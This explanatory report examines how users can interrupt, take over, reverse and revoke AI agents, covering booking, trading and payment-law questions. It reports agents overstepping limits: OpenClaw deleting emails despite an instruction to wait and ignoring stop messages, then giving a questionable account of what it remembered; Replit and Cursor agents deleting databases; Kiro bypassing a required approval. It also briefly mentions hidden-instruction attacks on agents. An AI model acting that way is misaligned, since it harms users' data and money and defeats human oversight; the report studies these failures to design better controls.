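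- Revocation withdraws a permission. It has to reach every session, account and background task in which the agent could use that permission.

Interrupting an agent doesn't have to end its task. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention as a change that lasts a limited time and then lets the automation resume, whereas an emergency stop terminates the process. In Herrmann's example, the driver of a car that is parking itself could pause it while a group of preschoolers passes, steer it by hand to keep it off the ground around a tree, or tell it to turn sooner just this once. Similarly, a user could pause an AI travel agent to check a calendar, take over to choose a seat, or raise the budget for one hotel.

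### A half-booked trip

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to Chicago. The airline has issued a \$400 ticket, and a hotel is holding a \$180 room until 8 pm without payment. The agent is comparing rental cars but hasn't booked one. The user learns their meeting has moved to another week and presses stop.

| Off-ramp | Flight, ticket issued | Hotel, on hold | Car, not booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The user still has the ticket | The hold continues until 8 pm | The agent doesn't book |
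| Takeover | The user still has the ticket and can contact the airline | The user can confirm, change or release the room | The user can book a car or leave it |
| Reversal | The airline cancels or changes the ticket if the fare allows it, perhaps for a fee | The hotel releases the room | There is nothing to undo |
| Revocation | The user still has the ticket, but the agent can't change it | The hold continues, but the agent can't confirm or release it | The agent can't book now or in a later session |

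The stop button prevents only the car booking. The hotel hold lapses by itself, but some reservations charge the customer unless they cancel. If the hotel hold were one of these, the user could stop the agent at seven and still owe \$180 at eight. A good stop screen would therefore list anything that will still go ahead after the agent stops.

The order of these steps matters too, because the agent can't cancel a flight once the user has revoked its access. If the agent is working properly and only the plans have changed, it makes sense for the user to have it cancel the bookings before they revoke its access. If the agent is malfunctioning, the user should revoke its access first and deal with the airline themselves.

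### Actions already in progress

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 systems and argues that regulators should require controls for interruption and takeover, partly so that developers can't later remove them for convenience. A user might press stop while an agent is in the middle of buying a ticket. The paper leaves open whether an interrupted agent should abort immediately or finish its current step.

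What the software should do when a user stops an agent depends on how far the action has got. If the agent has filled in the payment form for a flight but not sent it, the software can discard the action. Once the airline has received the order, it may still process it even if the agent stops. The software should then wait for the airline's reply or look up the order before reporting the result, because a user who is wrongly told that the purchase was cancelled might buy a second ticket.

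Letting an agent finish can be safer than stopping it partway through two linked actions. If an agent moving the user to a later flight stops after cancelling the old ticket but before buying the new one, the user is left without a seat. The software should pause, explain this and ask whether to complete the change, ideally while the new seat is still available.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that pauses an agent at the end of its current step. Each set of instructions has a version number, which goes up when the user pauses the agent and changes the task. TaskVM then discards any action the model was still preparing under the old number. The paper doesn't claim that TaskVM can undo actions already sent to an application. In automated tests, TaskVM passed the checks on pausing and stopping in all 36 tasks.

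Letting an agent finish its current step before it stops is safe only if the steps are small. A single step can be a command that deletes one email or one that deletes thousands.

### The inbox and the Mac mini

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence according to PC Gamer, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to review her email. She ran it on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone. In posts on X reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway.

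Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent went on running commands, with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes there.

Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle at once. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction but still had the task.

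When Yue asked afterwards, the agent gave a different account, saying that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. It also said it had saved a "hard rule" to get approval before any bulk operation. Its claim to remember is weak evidence, since Yue had just reminded it of the instruction. The new rule was only another instruction, like the one the agent had already failed to follow.

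OpenClaw did have a stop command. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue the software was hard-coded to respond to a plain "stop". She had sent three messages that a person would have understood, but none was just that word.

The developers soon expanded the list of stop phrases. According to OpenClaw's (2026) release notes, version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and allowed punctuation after a stop phrase. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also lists "stop don't do anything". Three of Yue's four messages would therefore abort the run today.

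A stop phrase still has to be the whole message. "Stop, you're deleting the wrong emails" isn't on the list, so by default OpenClaw would pass it to the model as guidance for the task in progress. Users can change a setting so that a new message aborts the current run instead. The help page tells users to ask the agent to end background processes, which is little help if the agent is ignoring their messages.

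A stop control must work whatever the model produces next, so the software that carries out the agent's commands should receive the stop signal directly and refuse to run anything more. OpenClaw already handles some other messages this way. Its Gateway, which connects chat apps to the agent, directly processes standalone commands that begin with a slash, according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*.

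A stop button on the phone would be better than a typed command, because users in a panic shouldn't have to remember the right phrase. If they must type, the software could pause whenever a user seems to be asking it to stop. It would sometimes pause by mistake, such as when someone writes "don't stop yet", but a few seconds' delay is less serious than the loss of an inbox, which could happen if the software missed a real request.

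The user also needs a way to act if the agent's own software fails. Yue might have been able to disconnect the agent through her Google account on her phone. That would probably have taken longer than pressing a button, but it wouldn't have required the Mac mini to respond.

### A taxonomy built from 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include Yue's case among the 695 in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, their taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. To find those involving agents, they searched for the names of 98 products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

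They then read the news reports behind each candidate and excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or a failure unrelated to how the agent and people interacted. To check their search, they also read 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed nearly 230 incidents in all, though all 23 fit the existing categories.

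Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 types and divided the incidents by the system's autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person was involved each time the system contributed something. In the other 242, the system acted on its own between the points where a person was involved. Many of the low-autonomy systems were chatbots or voice assistants, which are barely agents in the sense of software that books and buys things.

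Five of the 12 types concern stopping, repairing or limiting what an agent does. An incident can appear in more than one row.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during an explicit freeze on changes |
| The problem is visible, but there is no time to prevent it | 6 | 54 | A Cursor coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
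| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 | Yue's inbox |
| Nobody can undo or properly repair the result | 22 | 20 | Google's Antigravity wiped a drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files |
| A permission outlasts or outgrows its purpose | 16 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro used an engineer's access to bypass a required second approval |

Of the 81 incidents in the first row, 45 involved low autonomy. Wang and colleagues report that in those 45, control most often failed through the channel people used to instruct the system. For example, a journalist kept asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return to ordinary searches, but it kept urging him to leave his wife. He had no control that could have changed the subject. Microsoft later limited the length of conversations.

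People who regained control usually did so from outside the conversation, as Yue did by running to her computer. In Germany, an Amazon Alexa started playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, so his neighbours called the police, who unplugged it.

Even a perfect stop button would not help with the nine-second deletion in the second row, because nobody can read a warning, understand it and respond in that time. The agent's software has to delay such an action or refuse it.

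These counts don't show how often stop controls fail, because an agent that stops when told to rarely makes the news and so rarely enters the databases. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly more recent, so newer products or changes in what journalists report may explain some of the differences between the columns. The examples are more useful than the totals because they show what the people involved couldn't do.

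### What the agent hands over

If the user takes over the Chicago trip, the agent might leave them at a half-completed form on a car rental site. That page wouldn't show the ticket or the hotel hold. A proper handover would give them the airline's confirmation number, the deadline and fee for cancelling, and the time the hold ends. It would also list any message the agent had sent on their behalf and any request still waiting for a reply.

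As with the booking record, these details should come from the airline and the hotel. TaskVM similarly shows, for each part of a task, what the user wants, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. Someone postponing a project briefing by a day could see that the calendar has changed, the team announcement hasn't, and their flight booking is untouched.

Before TaskVM marks a task as finished, a separate verifier checks new screenshots. The verifier doesn't see the agent's reasoning, but in Yang and colleagues' tests it used the same model as the agent, so both could make the same mistake. Screenshots can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a booking page might show a new date even though the airline's system hasn't processed the refund.

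The agent's information can be out of date when the user hands the task back. If the user has moved the trip to the following week, an agent working from its earlier notes might book a car for the old dates. TaskVM flags conflicting changes for the user to resolve instead of overwriting them. Herrmann adds that users should be able to tell clearly when the automation has resumed.

### Making actions reversible

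An undo button works only if the action left something to restore. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that whether a user can undo an action depends on what the agent was permitted to do. If an agent can delete files only by moving them to a recycle bin, the user can restore them. Antigravity deleted files with a command that bypassed the bin, and attempts to recover them largely failed.

Backups help only if the agent can't delete them. The Cursor agent in the nine-second deletion had an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete the company's live database and every backup stored with it. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a backup under a different account would have let the company restore the data.

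Yue's emails may have been easier to recover. Wang and colleagues say more than 200 were irreversibly deleted, but in the exchange reported by Hindustan Times, the agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds. Archived or trashed emails are usually recoverable, at least for a while. A user who lets an agent tidy an inbox could allow it to archive and trash emails but not to empty the trash.

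An agent can announce what it is about to buy, and the software can then wait before paying so the user has time to cancel. Suppose a \$180 non-refundable room has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the user would notice half of such mistakes during an hour's delay. The delay then saves \$9 on average, so it is worthwhile unless waiting is likely to cost more than that. Unlike with a confirmation request, the purchase goes ahead without an answer, but the delay doesn't help a user who is asleep. Amazon gives customers 24 hours to cancel an auto-buy purchase, so they have much longer to notice a mistake.

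The agent can also put everything on hold before paying for anything. If the airline in the Chicago example had offered a hold, the user could have stopped the agent with nothing to undo. Holds would also prevent the agent from buying a flight and then finding no hotel. Not every seller offers them, though, and the first hold might expire while the agent is still arranging the last.

A refundable booking costs more but keeps reversal possible for longer. Take the earlier choice between a \$180 room with no refund and the same room with free cancellation for \$196. Let $q$ be the chance that the booking is wrong and $d$ the share of mistakes the user catches before the cancellation deadline. The refundable room always costs \$16 more, and it returns \$196 with probability $dq$. It is the better choice when

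$$196\,dq > 16, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{0.082}{d}.$$

A user who catches every mistake should pay extra for free cancellation if the chance of an error is above about 8%. For a user who catches half of them, the threshold is about 16%, because free cancellation helps only when the user notices the mistake and cancels.

When nobody can undo an action directly, a compensating action may counteract it. The idea comes from database research on sagas, which are long operations divided into steps, with a second step that makes up for each one if the operation fails. Yang and colleagues apply it to agents by sorting actions into three kinds:

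- Reversible actions leave no trace once undone, such as clearing an unsent draft.
- Compensatable actions have outside effects that a further action can offset, such as sending a correction after a mistaken announcement.
- Irreversible actions can't be restored, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement.

Software sometimes needs to know the details of an action to classify it. Buying a ticket may be compensatable on a flexible fare and irreversible on the cheapest one, so the software has to check the terms of sale. Even a successful cancellation may not fully undo the purchase, because the airline can keep a fee. Whether the airline owes a refund after an agent's mistake is a separate question of liability.

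An agent can take something from other people that neither it nor its user can give back. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

Before TaskVM rolls back a task, it shows a preview that lists the steps it can restore and marks those it can't fully offset. For the Chicago trip, a preview like this could show the user that releasing the hotel hold is free but the airline will keep \$60 of the fare.

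### Testing recovery controls with 37 people

Yang and colleagues had 37 people supervise an agent through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface, in varying order. The tasks included scheduling events and updating customer records. Partway through, something went wrong or changed, such as a colleague editing the same record, and the participant had to step in.

Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. The score combined four questions, and the biggest difference was in how well participants felt they could stop and redirect the agent (5.68 against 4.43). Eleven people used rollback in TaskVM, compared with two in chat. Two of the tasks called for an undo, but 13 of the 17 rollbacks in TaskVM took place in other tasks.

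These figures measure how people felt and which controls they used. They don't show that TaskVM produced better outcomes, because the agent's work was the same recording in both conditions. When someone intervened, the software matched their input to a prepared continuation. No one had to restore a working calendar or get a hotel to release a room. The difference in use may also be partly due to TaskVM displaying rollback prominently on the screen.

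Yang and colleagues scored whether each participant's own intervention was correct by the end of the task. Eighteen people got it right with TaskVM and 18 with chat, but no one got it right with both. About nine people would have done so if success with one interface had been unrelated to success with the other. Perhaps success depended mainly on which task a person got with which interface, in which case the score is weak evidence about either design.

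Participants also trusted the agent more when they used TaskVM (5.54 versus 4.36), although the agent behaved identically. This added trust could be a problem if a rollback button makes people less careful about actions it can't reverse. In Yan's experiment, too, people's sense of control poorly predicted how much overreach they blocked.

The automated tests provide some evidence about real recovery, but very few of the trials tested it. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. The two agents it was compared with succeeded in none of three and none of five, because neither had a restore function. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long overall as one of these agents and three times as long as the other. In a harder set of 18 tests from its development, TaskVM failed only one, which was a rollback task.

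Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live model and their own tasks. There was no chat interface for comparison, and the people who returned were those who had found TaskVM much less demanding than chat the first time. Two asked for automatic checkpoints where the agent was likely to fail, so users wouldn't have to predict its mistakes.

### Withdrawing permission everywhere

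Rolling back the Chicago bookings would not stop the agent from making new ones, so the user also has to revoke its permission. Closing the conversation may not be enough, because Michael and Roesner found that an old Claude Cowork session can keep its access when reopened.

The software should check permission before every action, not just at the start of a session. Otherwise a task that began on Monday could keep using access the user withdrew on Tuesday. Withdrawing access also has to cover scheduled tasks and any other agents the first one shared its access with. If the agent saved the user's card with an airline, someone has to remove the card there too.

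If a seller can verify the signature on a mandate without contacting anyone, it may accept a mandate that the user has already withdrawn. The seller or a payment company therefore has to check whether the mandate is still valid, or the mandate has to expire quickly.

Agents that use a person's own access are especially hard to cut off, because revoking that access can lock the person out too. If an agent has its own account, the user can close it and keep their own access. An agent that shares a person's access also gets that person's permissions. When Amazon assigned Kiro to fix a bug, the agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the usual two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

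Revoking an agent's access doesn't erase what it has already copied. Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it drew on stored copies. Some copies contained passwords or access keys, which the owners could make useless by replacing them. Users can't do that with a passport number or home address, so it is safer to withhold those details until the agent needs them for a booking.

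## What controls do trading agents need?

A user who stops a trading agent may still hold shares that are losing value, whereas stopping a shopping agent before it pays usually leaves the user owing nothing.

Prices also move while the user considers a request. If an agent proposes buying 50 shares at \$100 and the user approves 20 minutes later, the price may be \$103. A limit order partly solves this problem by setting the highest price the buyer will pay. If the user approves "50 shares at no more than \$101", they won't pay more than that however late they approve, although there may no longer be a seller at that price.

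Once a trade has gone through, the user generally can't return the shares. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but they don't cancel a purchase of the wrong share at a normal price. The user then has to sell the shares at whatever price buyers offer, so the cost of the mistake is unknown when the agent buys, whereas a mistaken order of returnable shoes costs roughly the postage.

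### Which brokers let agents place orders

Most brokers connect agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside services. Inskip's *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (2026) found in November that seven of the 14 brokers it covered ran their own MCP servers, all launched this year.

| Broker | Must the user approve each order? | Main limits on the agent |
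|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Yes | It can only draft orders |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | No | Cash in a separate partition; stocks and equity options only |
| Robinhood | By default for its own agents, but not for outside ones | Money in a separate account |
| Webull | Yes on its hosted server, no with tools on the user's computer | Caps on order value and quantity; a list of permitted shares |
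| Public, Agentic Brokerage | No, the user approves a strategy once | No cap the user can set |
| tastytrade | No, but the agent must first test the exact order | \$50,000 of buying power per order, unless the user changes it |
| Moomoo | Only if the user chooses | No separate account for the agent |
| TradeStation | Yes | The account's existing permissions |

When Interactive Brokers (2026) connected accounts to Claude in June, customers had to approve every trade. In October it added a way to let an agent trade alone. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, customers must first approve at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks. The agent can then trade alone in a partition that they fund with cash, where it cannot borrow or sell short. The requirement doesn't test whether the approved trades were good decisions, and ten trades are too few to show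 that an agent is reliable.

The partition protects the rest of the account only if the agent uses the official connection. Interactive Brokers warns that a customer who links a browser-based agent gives it unrestricted control of the account.

Robinhood (2026) launched its agent trading service in May with a separate account for the agent, a notification for every trade and a button to disconnect. Finder, a comparison site, cites Robinhood's figures of about 200,000 customers with agent accounts and more than \$1.6 billion in trades, an average of about \$8,000 per customer. The separate account limits losses, but an outside agent can still read the customer's other Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

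The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers place trades by instructing ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Agents can trade cryptocurrency through Robinhood, Webull and Public. Agents that handle crypto clearly need size limits. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent \$250,000 instead of a small tip.

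Approval catches fewer trading mistakes than a reader might expect from the table, because a valid order can rest on bad reasoning. Inskip asked Claude to design an options trade that would pay off if an oil fund rose to \$140. Claude chose the later of two expiry dates, partly because it gave "an extra week of time for the same cost". But if the fund reached \$140 just before the earlier date, the trade with the later expiry would be worth about \$6.30 a share, compared with \$8.30 for the one with the earlier expiry, a difference of \$200 on a standard 100-share contract. Inskip knew enough about options to see the error, but many customers would have seen a sensible explanation and an order at the expected price.

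### The rules for automated trading

Financial firms had to limit automated orders long before language models. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, or give customers such access. They must have controls reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance
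- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- restrict trading systems to authorised people and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. A customer's agent therefore can't switch them off.

The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require investment firms to use price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and to limit the value and volume of each order and the number of messages sent. Firms must also have a throttle. After a set number of repeated executions, it disables the strategy until a designated staff member turns it back on.

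The EU standards also require a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in an emergency. It does not reverse completed trades. Staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than \$460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it, so orders carrying the flag activated it on that server.

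Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Another function was supposed to stop it when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved that function without checking that Power Peg still worked. The server therefore kept sending orders, and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about \$3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another \$3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

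The SEC found several controls missing:

- Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it.
- The account that collected the unwanted positions had a \$2 million limit, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it. The final positions were more than 3,000 times as large.
- The system for monitoring positions relied on people watching it and produced no automatic alerts.
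- Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the new code, and no adequate guidance for staff on responding to a serious malfunction.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

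A cap on each order would have done little, because Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares. Webull's default cap for agents on a user's own computer is 1,000 shares and \$10,000 per order, which would stop one very large order but not a loop of small ones. A kill function would have cancelled any orders still waiting, but Knight also needed to block new ones. It would still have owned everything it had already bought.

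### What regulators have said about AI agents

Regulators have mostly said that existing rules still apply. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, first covered the risks of AI agents in its annual report in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by a FINRA executive, lists agents acting without human approval and exceeding the user's intended authority among the risks. The post created no new requirements and concerned agents used by FINRA's member firms, not by their customers.

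That difference leaves a gap, which US Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) raised in a June letter to the SEC. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended funding limits, position limits, order-size limits or trade approvals for customers' agents, and requested answers by 31 July. By 13 August, elmerdata.ai had found no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

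Britain's FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* reports that Sweden's regulator is not responsible for supervising agents that individuals build for themselves. In March 2025, the Swedish regulator joined the EU's markets regulator in warning people about taking investment advice from AI.

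In *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, the lawyer Anderson (2026) distinguishes an instruction to buy a set quantity at a set price from an instruction to develop and run a strategy. The first may be little more than an ordinary order given in conversation, while the second gives the agent discretion over investments. This distinction also matters for controls, because a price and quantity limit covers nearly everything that can go wrong with the first instruction, but an agent running a strategy can lose money through a long series of permitted orders.

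The market access rule doesn't close this gap for the user. A broker can check that a customer has \$10,000 to spend, but an order that puts all of it into one company's shares may pass even if the customer didn't want that.

### A 3% limit and an 8% loss

Suppose an agent has bought 100 shares at \$100 each, and the user has set a loss limit of 3%, or \$300. The usual way to apply such a limit is a stop-loss order, which tells the broker to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, here \$97. The shares close at \$100, but bad news arrives overnight and they open at \$92.

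No trade takes place at \$97, so the order can't sell there. The opening price triggers it, and the shares sell at about \$92. The user loses about \$800, although the limit was \$300.

A stop-limit order adds a minimum price. With a trigger of \$97 and a minimum of \$96, the order wouldn't sell at \$92. The user would still hold the shares, with an \$800 paper loss that could shrink or grow. This order prevents a sale below the minimum price, whereas an ordinary stop-loss order makes a sale likely. Neither can guarantee a maximum loss of \$300.

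A smaller position can keep the loss from a given fall within the limit. If the user can afford to lose $L$ and wants to survive an overnight fall of $g$, the position should be no larger than

$$V = \frac{L}{g}.$$

To limit a loss to \$300, a user can cap the position at \$3,750 if they assume an 8% fall, or \$1,500 if they assume a 20% fall. The user still has to guess how bad a fall might be, but unlike a stop-loss order at \$97, the cap doesn't depend on finding a buyer at that price.

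Position limits are even more important because AI models seem to favour concentrated bets. Realtid cites research, reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which models that built investment strategies tended to choose a few expensive, much-publicised companies and didn't beat passive benchmarks.

It also matters whether the agent or the broker enforces the loss limit. One of Interactive Brokers' sample instructions is "Close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis". If the agent has to watch the price and place the sale, the limit fails whenever the agent does. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes an investor whose Claude agents run from his laptop. If the laptop lost its connection, a limit of this kind would stop working, but a stop-loss order already placed with the broker would stay in force.

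Orders from Interactive Brokers' autonomous agents expire at the end of the day. A stop-loss order placed on Monday offers no protection when the market opens on Tuesday, unless the agent or the user has placed another.

### Three meanings of "stop"

A user who presses stop might want the agent to stop placing new orders, cancel open orders, or sell everything, and these can have very different results.

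Suppose the agent holds the same 100 shares, bought at \$100, and has two open orders. One will buy 50 more if the price falls to \$95. The other, a stop-loss order, will sell the original 100 if it falls to \$90. The user presses stop when the price is \$98. The table shows the gain or loss before fees if the price then falls steadily to \$88 or rises to \$110, assuming each order trades at its stated price.

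| What the button does | Price falls to \$88 | Price rises to \$110 |
|---|---|---|
| Places no new orders | −\$1,350 | +\$1,000 |
| Cancels all open orders | −\$1,200 | +\$1,000 |
| Cancels open orders and sells everything at \$98 | −\$200 | −\$200 |
| Cancels the purchase but keeps the stop-loss order | −\$1,000 | +\$1,000 |

If the button only blocks new orders, the agent's earlier order still buys 50 shares as the price falls. Cancelling every order prevents that purchase but also removes the user's protection. According to Inskip, this is why tastytrade warns that cancelling an order isn't automatically safe. Its server still lets agents cancel orders without the test it requires for new ones.

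Selling everything gives the best result in the falling market and the worst in the rising one. It is also an investment decision that the user may not have meant to make by pressing a button. The sale could be especially costly in a panic. Foster and Sherman warn that agents trained on similar data may react to the same signals together, and if thousands of them sell at once, each will probably get a worse price.

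The version in the last row seems the best default for a user who wants the agent to stop but hasn't decided what to do with the shares. It should come with a separate sell button and a screen listing the remaining positions and orders.

Interactive Brokers' process for revoking an agent's access is closest to the first row. Revoking access doesn't automatically cancel pending or partly completed orders, so the customer has to find and cancel them. Robinhood presents its disconnect button as a way to pause trading. Its *Trading with your agent* describes a tool that an agent could use to cancel orders one at a time, but users who no longer trust an agent shouldn't have to rely on that agent to cancel their orders.

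### When nobody is watching

A firm can pay people to watch its algorithms during trading hours, but an individual using an agent has to sleep and go to work. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", but it also makes customers responsible for monitoring them. Its notifications are useful to someone holding their phone, but if the customer is asleep, they will go unanswered, as Knight's 97 emails did.

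Price collars, order caps and separate account funding work well when the user is absent, because software can enforce them without waiting for an answer. Separate funding is the most dependable of these if the account can't borrow, sell short or draw on the user's other money. It limits the loss to the deposit, but an agent could lose most of the deposit without any order exceeding its limits. If it keeps buying and reselling a cryptocurrency, and each round trip costs 0.1% of the balance, it will have lost about 63% of the account after 1,000 round trips.

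A daily limit on the number or total value of trades would interrupt that loop. The EU's throttle is a good model because it disables the strategy until a person turns it back on. For an individual, the software could pause purchases after ten trades or a \$300 loss and leave protective orders in place until the user returns. None of the broker controls that Inskip describes automatically pauses an agent after a set loss, though Interactive Brokers slows the rate at which agents can submit orders.

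Pausing an agent can be costly too. If the agent has completed only half of a paired trade, in which one position offsets the risk of another, a pause could leave the user more exposed than before. Brokers would need to let the agent finish a protective trade, or keep such strategies out of unattended accounts.

The kill function is least useful when the user is away, because somebody has to notice the problem and use it. Brokers could make it partly automatic by requiring the user to renew the agent's authority, perhaps once a day, and cancelling its open buy orders if they don't. For shares, the renewal could come before the market opens. Cryptocurrency trades all night, so the user would have to either stop the agent at bedtime or leave it only as much money as they could afford to lose by morning.

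## Who bears the loss when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing?

Payment law protects people from charges they didn't authorise, such as those a thief makes with a stolen card. When an AI agent buys the wrong shoes, the user disputes the result, but they authorised the agent and perhaps the payment too.

Kiplinger, a personal finance publisher, compares using an agent to handing someone a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still regards the charge as authorised. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks treat an agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but he is mostly right under US rules.

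The user's position depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | Likely position under payment law | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief stole a credential | Someone breaks into the user's shopping account and orders a phone | Unauthorised, so the bank or card issuer bears most of the loss | The user rarely needs one |
| A seller deceived the agent | A fake shop takes payment for shoes that don't exist | Usually authorised, but a card user can dispute goods that never arrive | A claim against the seller, if the user can find it |
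| The agent exceeded a stated limit | The user asks it to find a shirt but not buy one, and it buys one | Contested, and probably authorised in the US if the user gave the agent access | The merchant's returns policy or a claim against the agent's provider |
| The agent chose badly within the limits | It buys concert seats with a restricted view | Authorised | The merchant's returns policy or a legal right to cancel |

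These cases can overlap. A seller who hides instructions in a web page, for example, may trick an agent into exceeding a limit.

### Unauthorised charges in the US

The Truth in Lending Act caps a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use at \$50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the customer received no benefit. Apparent authority depends on what the merchant could reasonably believe from the customer's conduct. In Luitel's shirt example, the user told the agent not to buy, so it had no actual authority. But if the user had connected the agent to their shopping account weeks earlier, the retailer could reasonably think it was allowed to order. A user who keeps the shirt has also received a benefit.

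The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover debit cards and bank transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most \$50. After that the cap is \$500, and there may be no cap if the customer ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days.

Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. This limits how much the shirt buyer can benefit from the regulation's general test, which depends only on whether the person making the transfer had actual authority. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The customer is fully liable unless they have told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

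A lawyer could argue that an AI agent isn't a "person", so the exclusion doesn't apply. That argument may not help the user, because software that isn't a person looks like the user's own tool, which would mean the user made the transfer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. No settled rule covers AI agents yet, but anyone who disconnects an agent would be wise to tell the bank too.

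### Contracts that software makes

A merchant's claim to the money also depends on contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The user therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that they never saw it.

UETA does have a provision for errors. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 on a website that gives them no chance to correct the order. They can cancel if they promptly tell the seller and return the goods unused. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

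But this right protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's software. If the shopper asked for one umbrella and their own agent ordered 11, the shopper made no such mistake, so the wording doesn't cover this case.

Another part of the provision may be more useful. If both sides agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. A merchant that agreed to check users' signed AP2 mandates but didn't might therefore lose a sale. But the provision concerns errors in transmission between the parties, and a court might decide that an agent's bad choice isn't one.

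In other cases, the ordinary law of mistake applies under UETA. US courts can release a buyer from a contract because of a one-sided mistake if the seller had reason to know about it. An order for 400 umbrellas to a private flat might qualify, but an order for a pair of shoes in the wrong size wouldn't.

### Authentication and cancellation in Europe

In the EU and the UK, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Customers may have to bear up to €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK, and more if they were grossly negligent.

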